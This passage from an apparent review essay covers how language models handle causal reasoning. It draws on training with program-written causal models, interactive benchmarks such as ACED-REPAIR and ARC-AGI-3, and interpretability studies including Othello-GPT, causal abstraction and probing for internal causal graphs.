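1. A language model writes a structural causal model as a computer program, adding one variable at a time. The variables have meaningless four-letter names.
2. Running the program with a variable changed gives the correct answer to questions about interventions and counterfactuals.
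3. The model in training, a version of Qwen with three billion weights, attempts the questions. The researchers keep only the solutions that reach a correct answer.
4. They train the model on those solutions and move on to larger systems, from two variables up to eight.

The researchers then tested the model on new systems with up to ten variables. Some of these systems had medical content, which was absent from the model's training. An answer counted as correct only if every required variable was right, so the percentages are low.

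| | Meaningless names | Medical content |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion weights, before training | 14.7 | 18.3 |
| The same model after training | 39.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights, untrained | 22.5 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7 | 60.9 |

The small model came close to GPT-5.5 on systems like those it was trained on, but remained far behind on medical ones. Its skill also transferred from programs to English descriptions, and to problems built by other researchers. Training that moved gradually from small systems to large ones worked better than training on either size alone. A model with seven billion weights improved about as much from training on systems it had written itself as from training on systems written by GPT-5.

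The systems were new and the names meaningless, so recall can't explain these gains, and old test questions are an unlikely source. But the task is narrower than causal reasoning in general. The model receives every rule of the system and has to trace what happens when one variable changes, much like following a computer program by hand. It never has to find the rules, decide whether a confounder explains a correlation, or say that the data don't settle the answer. When several counterfactual outcomes fit the observations, Astorga and colleagues accept any of them as correct.

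## Models that must gather their own evidence

Most of the written questions in the last section included the information needed to answer them. In a stricter kind of test, the model has to gather that information itself. It chooses what to try, interprets the result and decides when it knows enough to stop. If the system it experiments on is new, an answer memorised from training text helps little, though a memorised strategy may still help. Small networks can learn to experiment by practising on many similar puzzles, but researchers usually give the tests below to general-purpose language models without such practice.

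### One object or two

The simplest of these tests comes from developmental psychology. A blicket detector is a box that lights up when somebody puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes a version with four objects, two of which are blickets. Suppose the blickets are A and C. Depending on which of two possible rules applies, the box lights up when either A or C is on it, or only when both are.

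| Objects on the box | Either blicket is enough | The box needs both |
|---|---|---|
| A | on | off |
| B | off | off |
| C | on | off |
| D | off | off |
| A and B | on | off |
| A and C | on | on |

If either blicket is enough to light the box, a player can find both by trying each of the four objects alone. If the box needs both, those four tests leave it dark. That result eliminates the "either" rule, but any of the six pairs could still be the blickets. Repeating the single tests would never narrow them down, so the player has to start combining objects.

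Players can also easily stop too early. If a player begins with A and C together, the box lights up under both rules. Someone who expects one object to be enough may see no reason to continue, but removing A or C would show whether one is enough.

*Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), by Kosoy and colleagues, studied how children aged four to six approach this problem. An overhypothesis is a general belief about how things of a certain kind work, such as whether detectors need one object or two. Some children saw demonstrations that suggested a relevant set of rules, while others saw ambiguous demonstrations. All of them then explored a new detector with three objects in new colours and shapes. They explored in many different ways, which suggests that they were considering a variety of rules.

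*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) adapted the task for learning algorithms. The researchers noted that algorithms shown the same scenes as the children would be at a disadvantage, because they would also have to learn to recognise objects. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* summarises the results. The 2022 study tested the reinforcement learning agents mentioned earlier, which failed on causal structures they had not trained on. Agents trained by imitation failed in the same way, and the language models GPT-3 and PaLM could not work out the causal structure from observations. Both language models are far weaker than current ones. Comparing the children with the trained agents also has the same problem as comparing people with the DQN, because a four-year-old has already handled many objects and machines.

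*Separable Pathways* also describes a 2025 study by GX-Chen and colleagues, who let language model agents experiment with the detector. The agents reliably discovered rules under which any one blicket was enough, but failed when the detector needed a combination. Adults have the same bias, while young children explore more evenly. The models may have learned the bias from text written by adults. Assuming that one cause is enough may be a sensible first guess, since one switch usually turns on a lamp, but it becomes a fault if it stops the agent from running the test that would correct it.

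*Failing to Falsify* measures a related fault, confirmation bias. Over 45 turns, a model alternately guesses the rule and tests a set of objects. The researchers compare how often it tests sets that fit its current guess with how often it tests sets that don't. This ratio is only a rough guide to how well the model experiments, because testing a set that fits the guess can still refute it. For example, a model that thinks either A or C is enough can refute that guess by testing A alone.

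### Repairing a failing system

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a much larger problem. In its main test, ACED-REPAIR, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has dropped, and a language model has to recommend a fix. The model can choose from about 25 controls and measure 26 signals. It can run 15 experiments, each of which either measures 400 units as they are or sets some of the controls on 400 new units. It can also write code to analyse the results.

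In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day, but the best rate is 25.6. The shortfall causes a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because of a confounder, a hidden difference between planting groups. Correcting the irrigation raises a typical yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

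The researchers assigned these causal roles at random, so knowing about real greenhouses doesn't help. A fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best fix they could find. If the best fix reached 1,040 in the greenhouse, a recommendation would have to reach 1,005. The model must also identify a signal that tracks the hidden cause, list the misleading correlates and say in which direction each effective control works. The researchers accept an answer only if both the fix and this explanation pass.

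The test covered 12 models and 54 systems. GPT-6 Astra had 43% of its answers accepted, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%, each averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models scored below 4%. The test did not include the newest models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

The researchers could simulate every experiment, so they could see how far each investigation got. The table shows the percentage of systems on which a model reached each point in its first run. A "true lever" is a control that acts on the cause of the problem.

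| | Tested a true lever alone | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

Most failures came from the choice of experiments. Weaker models often failed to test the right control by itself. The two GPT-6 models nearly always tested it, but then missed the right dose or a second control that the fix required. Models rarely failed to use the evidence they gathered, since those that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time.

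Explaining the fix was harder, and only 55% of working fixes came with a correct causal account. A model can evidently find a working control by trial and error without learning why other signals correlate with the outcome, so a successful intervention does not prove that the model's causal account is correct.

The success rate also depended heavily on the type of problem. The next table shows the percentage of systems that a model fixed, whether or not it could explain the fix.

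| What the fix requires | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the one setting that reaches a hidden cause | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| Moving a control against the observed correlation | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Combining two controls that work mainly together | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Fixing two independent causes | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Treating one subgroup differently and fixing a second cause | 0 | 6 | 0 |

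Problems that require combining two controls resemble the blicket detector that needs two objects. Opus 5.5 almost always failed at these problems, as the 2025 agents did with the detector, but the GPT-6 models solved them at least half the time. Learning from human text therefore does not inevitably produce the bias towards single causes. The GPT-6 figures come from only 18 attempts at each type of problem, so a score of 6% means one success.

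Limited memory explains some of the failures. At each turn, a model saw only its latest result and its own notes, though it could run code on the stored data to recover more. When Chen and colleagues showed models the whole history, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%, and that of the small open model Qwen3.8-27B from 4% to 19%. GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve, but its results varied widely across three identical runs (43%, 22% and 31%).

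A short script fixed 51% of the systems, about as many as the best model, GPT-6 Astra, which fixed 53%. On the full set of 540, the script fixed 53% and Opus 5.5 fixed 37%. The script measures each system once, ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions and then adjusts the dose. It succeeded because it used correlations only to decide what to test. It had perfect memory of its data, which the models lacked, but no knowledge of greenhouses or confounding, so even a fairly high fix rate is modest evidence of causal understanding. Problems with two independent causes or different subgroups are a better test, because the script never solved them.

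The researchers' companion test, ACED-QUERY, tells the model what to find out, such as which treatment would help most patients without harming a protected group. The best models answered between 90% and 94% of the main questions correctly, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had repaired almost nothing in the other test. Deciding what to investigate was evidently a separate difficulty. Models still made some errors in drawing conclusions. With no limit on turns, about a third of the failed attempts had produced strong evidence for the correct answer.

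### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in abstract reasoning, released a set of games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and how to win. On each turn, a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a key, click a cell or undo a move, depending on the game. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. Players need only basic expectations about objects, geometry, simple physics and agents with goals, much like the "start-up software" that Lake and colleagues described.

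The score depends on how many actions a model takes, and thinking doesn't count as an action. If a typical successful person needs 10 actions to finish a level and a model needs 20, the model scores (10/20)² = 25% for that level. If it needed 100, it would score 1%, but the foundation stops a model that uses five times the human number of actions. Later levels count for more.

The foundation reports that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Individual results varied widely. In one game listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, six of ten players finished all seven levels, while another player finished none. The human baseline is the median for players who completed a level, so it leaves out those who got stuck.

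When the games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined how two models from that spring failed. Most often, a model correctly identified an effect, such as a key rotating an object, but inferred the wrong explanation of how the game worked.

The scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored up to 99.9% on games the foundation keeps private. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December results. In the table, the standard setup lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the developer's memory features, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns.

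| | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | no result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | no result |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | no result |

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Lake and colleagues criticised the DQN for learning slowly, and even EfficientZero trained on two hours of play per Atari game. On these games, at least, a network with enough earlier training now learns from less experience than a typical successful person. But it does far more computation. One nearly perfect run cost $17,332, or about $315 a game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus a bonus for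 finishing.

### The model and the program around it

A harness is a program that passes observations to a model and carries out the model's actions. It can contribute a great deal to a score, so the score reflects both the model and the harness.

The adapted setup adds memory. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% with it at every level of reasoning effort, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from keeping its earlier reasoning and compressing long histories. With those changes, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first in the standard setup. Since the adapted setup gives no advice or strategies for the games, the ability to discover the rules must come mostly from the model. The adapted setup also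 seems the fairer comparison with people, since they can remember their earlier reasoning and the standard setup tests note-taking as well.

A harness built for particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation also published a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves.

Other harnesses give the model a general method. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything observed so far and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% in the standard setup to 95%. But the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 using a more powerful setting and kept the better result. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2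 & 3 Agents*, used a smaller open model that tested guesses with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed and rejected rules. It scored 75.56% on a competition's public leaderboard. Both systems relied on people for the idea of testing explicit hypotheses, but the model had to come up with the hypotheses itself.

GPT-6 Astra also did some of this without such instructions. It recorded objects, rules and plans in its notes, using a compact notation it had devised. In a harness that let it run code, it wrote programs that modelled a maze, its guards and their patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. This is fairly direct evidence that it used an explicit model of the game, at least in that harness.

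### Search, familiar games and hidden causes

A player can sometimes win without understanding the rules by trying actions until something works. This was more of a concern in an early preview of ARC-AGI-3, which ranked players first by levels completed and only then by actions. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that the preview's limits allowed up to 96,000 steps in a game. Such broad search can't explain the scores of late 2026, because the newer limit stops it early. A model can still search through possible moves in its reasoning or in code, but only after it has worked out roughly what each move does.

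Resemblance to known games is harder to rule out. The designers tried to make every game new and made the private games unlike the public ones. Still, a maze with guards is a familiar idea, and developers could train models on thousands of similar games. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their colour code without being given it. People also have experience with other games, so using it is not cheating, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that a model could learn an unfamiliar kind of system.

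The games also leave out much of what makes causal learning difficult. Nothing moves until the player acts, and the same action in the same state always has the same result, so there is no noise to average out. If a guard that moves every turn seems to respond to a particular key, the player can check by pressing another. Players also don't have to interpret records distorted by a confounder. ACED-REPAIR includes both noise and distorted records, which may be why GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every game but gave acceptable answers to fewer than half of the repair problems. The two tests also differ in their limits on experiments and memory, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

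Another limitation is that each ARC-AGI-3 game has its own fixed way to win. Lake and colleagues cared about whether a player could use the same knowledge for new goals. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, whose authors include Tenenbaum, tested this more directly with AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. A player first explores a world with no goal or score, restarting it as often as necessary. The player then faces one of three tasks:

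- In prediction, the player fills in hidden parts of the final picture in a sequence.
- In change detection, the player reports when the world stops following its original rules.
- In planning, the player chooses actions that lead to a given arrangement.

Suppose that in a game, a click releases a block that falls until it hits something. A player who has learned this rule can work out where a hidden block must be, notice when blocks start to float, and stack them into a tower. A player who has only memorised a winning series of clicks can't do all three.

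Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five leading models, and the people did substantially better. The researchers attribute the gap to how the models explored and how they revised their beliefs. These results predate the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. AutumnBench would be a useful test for those models, because high scores on all three tasks would show that a model had learned how a world works, not just how to win in it.

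## Evidence from inside the networks

A correct answer to a causal question doesn't show whether a network used a causal model to reach it. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't settle this either, because it concerns only what one could infer from a robust agent's choices. Researchers can learn more by recording the activity of a network's units, then changing that activity and observing how the output changes.

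### Two meanings of "causal"

Studies of this kind use "causal" in two senses, which *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) calls within-model and behind-data causality. Within-model causality is about which parts of the network produce its output. If switching off a unit changes the answer, that unit is one of the answer's causes. Behind-data causality is about causal relationships in the world that the network has learned about, such as the effect of exercise on health.

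Whether a network can reason causally depends on what it represents about the world. Researchers can investigate this by intervening on its internal activity, but showing that this activity causes the output does not by itself show causal reasoning, because a pocket calculator's output also has internal causes.

A causal model of a network's own computation is easy to confuse with a causal model of the world. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) derives structural causal models from a transformer's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each word in a text influences the processing of the others. But a strong link from "smoke" to "fire" may mean only that one word helped to predict the other, which would be true whether smoke causes fire or fire causes smoke. According to Mohammadpour and Franke, a related earlier study of attention estimates a causal model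 of the network's own computation.

### How to test for an internal model

Suppose a language model reads the description of the 1,000 people and answers that 700 would be healthy if everyone exercised. A researcher who wanted to know whether it had used an arrow from age to exercise could proceed as follows:

1. Give the network many similar stories. In half of them a third variable affects exercise, as age does, and in the other half exercise affects the third variable, as with fitness. Record the activity of one layer for each story.
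2. Find a direction that separates the two groups. The activity of 1,000 units is a list of 1,000 numbers, so one can subtract the average list for one group from the average list for the other. Another option is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activity and names the group.
3. Take a new story about age and shift the activity along that direction until it resembles the activity for a fitness story. Leave the text and the network's weights alone.
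4. Let the network finish. If it uses the arrow, its answer should change from 700 to 820, because the whole gap between exercisers and others would now count as an effect of exercise.
5. Repeat the test with random shifts of the same size, which should not produce 820.

The second step alone would prove little, because the probe might have detected the word "fitness" rather than the arrow, or found information that the network never uses. The fourth step is a much stricter test, because few accidental changes would produce exactly the number that the other causal graph implies.

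### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's discs by trapping them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to continue lists of moves. The model was given only the name of each square in the order of play, without the board or the rules. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second model, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, did almost as well (0.02%), so memorising games can't explain the result.

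Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of that activity, got more than 20% of squares wrong in every layer. A slightly more complex probe got 1.7% wrong in the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activity until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They had to repeat the adjustment in later layers, which otherwise tended to restore the original board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted every wrong or missing move. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 when they left its activity alone. On another 1,000 positions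 that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network can't have learned the right moves for those positions from any game, so it must have been working them out from the encoded board.

The linear probes had failed because researchers used them to look for black and white discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the network instead represents whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. Linear probes can read the board in those terms, and researchers can edit the network's representation of it with simple addition and subtraction. Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found similar board features in all of them.

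Training on prediction alone can therefore produce an internal model of something the network never observes, and the network can use that model to compute its output. But Othello is an easy case. The board and the rules completely determine which moves are legal, and nothing confounds that relationship, so Othello-GPT never had to distinguish a cause from a correlation.

### Causal abstraction and its main difficulty

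Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain a formal version of the editing test. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if changing the network and then translating the result into the simple model's terms gives the same outcome as making the corresponding change in the simple model. In symbols,

τ(network after i) = model after ω(i),

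where i is a change to the network, τ translates the network's states and ω translates the changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a foundation for research into how networks work.

One of their examples is a circuit with four inputs. It checks whether the first two inputs match, checks whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if both checks give the same result. Geiger and colleagues also describe a small neural network that does this job. Two of its units compute x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, with negative results set to zero, so the units are equal only if the third and fourth inputs match. We can test whether these two units play the part of the circuit's second check:

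1. Run the network on the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output should mean 0.
2. Run it on 1, 1, 0, 0 and note the activity of the two units. Here the second pair matches.
3. Run it on 1, 1, 0, 1 again, but give the two units their activity from the other run.
4. Check the output. In the circuit, changing the second check to "match" changes the output to 1, so the network's output should now mean 1 too.

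Researchers call this an interchange intervention. If it works for every pair of inputs and every part of the circuit, the circuit is a good description of what the network does.

The difficulty, which philosophers noticed long ago, is that with enough freedom in matching states, almost any physical system would count as running almost any program. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for neural networks in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the translation from network activity to the algorithm's states can be any function, every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak conditions. One condition is that different inputs produce different activity, which lets a complicated enough translation recover the input and carry out the algorithm itself.

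They also showed that this happens in practice, using a language task in which the model must work out who receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to ...". With a flexible translation, untrained language models with random weights passed 100% of the interchange tests.

Restricting the translation to linear functions removes the problem, but it may miss information that networks encode in more complicated ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Their results suggest a partial answer, since the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. If a simple translation produces a match in a trained network but not in an untrained one, the match is therefore still informative.

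The Othello result holds up fairly well against this objection. Li and colleagues trained their probe only to read the board from the network's activations, so the change in the network's moves after they edited those activations was a separate check. The probe did badly on an untrained network, the edits worked even for boards that legal play cannot produce, and later researchers found a linear encoding of the board. Studies that search for a translation until the interventions succeed, without such controls, are much weaker evidence.

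### A street map that seemed to be missing

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* by Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) is often cited against the idea that prediction produces world models. Vafa and colleagues argue that making legal moves is a poor test of whether a system has a world model. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full. Yet the program has no information about the board.

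Researchers trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street, and a third from random routes. Nearly all the next turns the networks predicted were legal, and 97% of the routes produced by the first network were the shortest possible.

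The researchers then used a stricter test, called compression. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, whatever can legally follow one can legally follow the other. A network with a correct map would treat the two routes alike and score 1, but the best of the three scored 0.50. The researchers also reconstructed a map from the routes produced by the network trained on random routes. It included streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate distorted the map much less, so occasional mistakes didn't seem to explain the distortion.

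These tests used only the networks' outputs. Two years later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) looked inside the same networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random routes. The researchers averaged its activity at each intersection and used these averages to read the taxi's position on new routes. To test whether the network used this encoded position, they took cases where the taxi was one move from its destination and replaced the encoded position with another intersection, also one move away but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the move that would have been right from the new position. It chose that move in 8% of cases when they substituted random intersections, and never when they left the encoded position unchanged.

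The table combines results from the two studies. An intersection counts as readable if the researchers could identify it from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. A street counts as readable if they could predict from the activity which intersection it led to. In the detour test, Vafa and colleagues replaced three quarters of the network's moves with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes despite detours | Readable intersections | Readable streets |
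|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random | 0.50 | 74% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The network trained on random routes had a good map but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. When the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination, which almost never happens in training, the pattern for its true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can interfere. The network may then choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct pattern, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so weak patterns may not be the whole explanation.

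Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still looks right for the other two networks, which planned excellent routes without a usable map. They had also found the same contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well on their stricter tests and one trained on championship games did badly. Random moves may be more informative because they don't depend on a player's or driver's goal, much as assigning treatments by coin toss removes confounding from a medical trial. But there were also far more random routes (91 million, compared with 2.9 million shortest ones) and far more random games, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

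### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts the paths of planets also learns why they move that way. Kepler could predict orbits from their shapes, but Newton's law of gravitation also explained the orbits and applied to other problems. By this law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

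The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it was used on a comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

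This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge of the underlying law, though the comparison is somewhat unfair. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the network may have had no way to infer that mass, which the formula includes. That can't explain why it missed the effect of distance, which it could have worked out from the positions. The test also measured what the network did after further training, not what it represented beforehand. A network could contain useful information about forces that brief retraining doesn't use.

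Vafa and colleagues found a possible reason for such failures when they retrained Othello networks to draw the board. The boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right next moves, as if the networks had kept only what they needed for prediction. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network also represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways. But it still distinguishes the individual intersections, so grouping states by their legal moves doesn't rule out a detailed map.

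### Networks that represent causes

A board or a street map contains no confounders. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) came much closer to Pearl's question in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* by looking for a structural causal model inside a transformer.

The experiment used all 59,049 systems of four variables in which every arrow weight and constant term is −1, 0 or 1, and each system had a four-letter name. The transformer learned to predict two kinds of text in an invented language. Some texts reported the values of a system's variables, usually after an intervention had set one or two of them. Others stated a counterfactual question about a system and its correct answer. For 1,000 of the systems, the training texts included only reports.

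The network answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 systems with an average error of 0.016, about the same as for the other systems. Always giving the average answer would have produced an error of 2.24. The network had evidently learned each system's structure from the reports and learned a general method for answering counterfactuals from the questions, and it could combine the two.

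Butkus and Kriegeskorte then trained linear probes to read each arrow and constant from the network's activity just after it processed a system's name. In the seventh of the network's 12 layers, the probes were right 45% to 100% of the time, depending on the item, compared with 33% for guessing. In one example, they edited the activity so that the probe reported an arrow from the first variable to the second where there had been none. The network's answers to a counterfactual question changed to those the altered system would give.

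This is the most direct evidence here that a network trained only to predict text can form a causal model and use it. It counts against Pearl's claim that such training can't go beyond association, but not against the causal hierarchy theorem, because the training text described interventions. The evidence for the edit is thin, since the short version of the study shows only one example. Some of the probes were far less accurate than the network's answers, so the network must store part of each system in a form those probes can't read. The network learned each system during training, under a fixed name, so the experiment doesn't show that it could work out a new system from a table of results.

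Mohammadpour and Franke studied even smaller transformers, with 4,051 weights each, in more detail. Their networks read symbols for a cause and its two effects, in random order. Suppose each effect matches the cause 80% of the time, and the cause is equally likely to be plus or minus. If one effect is plus, the cause is plus with probability 0.8, and the other effect is plus with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If we raised the probability that the cause is plus to 0.95, the probability that the other effect is plus should rise to 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77.

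The researchers found a direction in the networks' activity that tracked the evidence about the cause. When they shifted the activity along it, the predictions for the cause and for the other effect changed together, closely following this rule. All 45 networks also handled combinations of symbols the researchers had left out of training, though less accurately than familiar ones.

The networks had therefore found the hidden variable that links the two effects, but they had not necessarily learned that it is a cause. A chain running from one effect through this variable to the other would produce the same data. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that the data can't reveal the variable's exact causal role, so no examination of these networks could show that they had learned that role from the data.

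### Large language models

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) also edited the activity of language models, using prompts that contained long sequences of steps along either a grid or a ring. Replacing a model's activity for one structure with its activity for the other shifted its predictions towards the new structure, even for links that the prompt had never shown. The links show only what is next to what, so the result concerns graphs in general, not causal graphs.

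A causal graph can also be recovered from a model that doesn't use it. In *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, Math and Lienhart use a trained network's predictions to infer causal links from a single sequence of events, such as fault codes from a vehicle. This is useful for causal discovery, but their method, rather than the network, infers the links. The title overstates this evidence, which doesn't show that the network reasons with the graph.

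A full account of how a large model works would answer many of these questions, but nobody has one yet. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains that his team has turned to a more pragmatic way of studying the insides of networks, based on testable tasks relevant to the safety of today's models.

Without a complete account of how a large network works, it is much easier to show that it uses a causal model for a particular question than to show that it doesn't. If researchers find the arrow from age to exercise inside the network, reverse it and see the answer change from 700 to 820, they have good evidence of a causal model, even if they don't understand most of the network. A failed search is only weak evidence against one, because they may have looked for the wrong variable, as researchers did with the first linear probes in Othello. Success on one question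 also doesn't show how the network answers another, since it could use a causal model for the first and a shortcut for the second.
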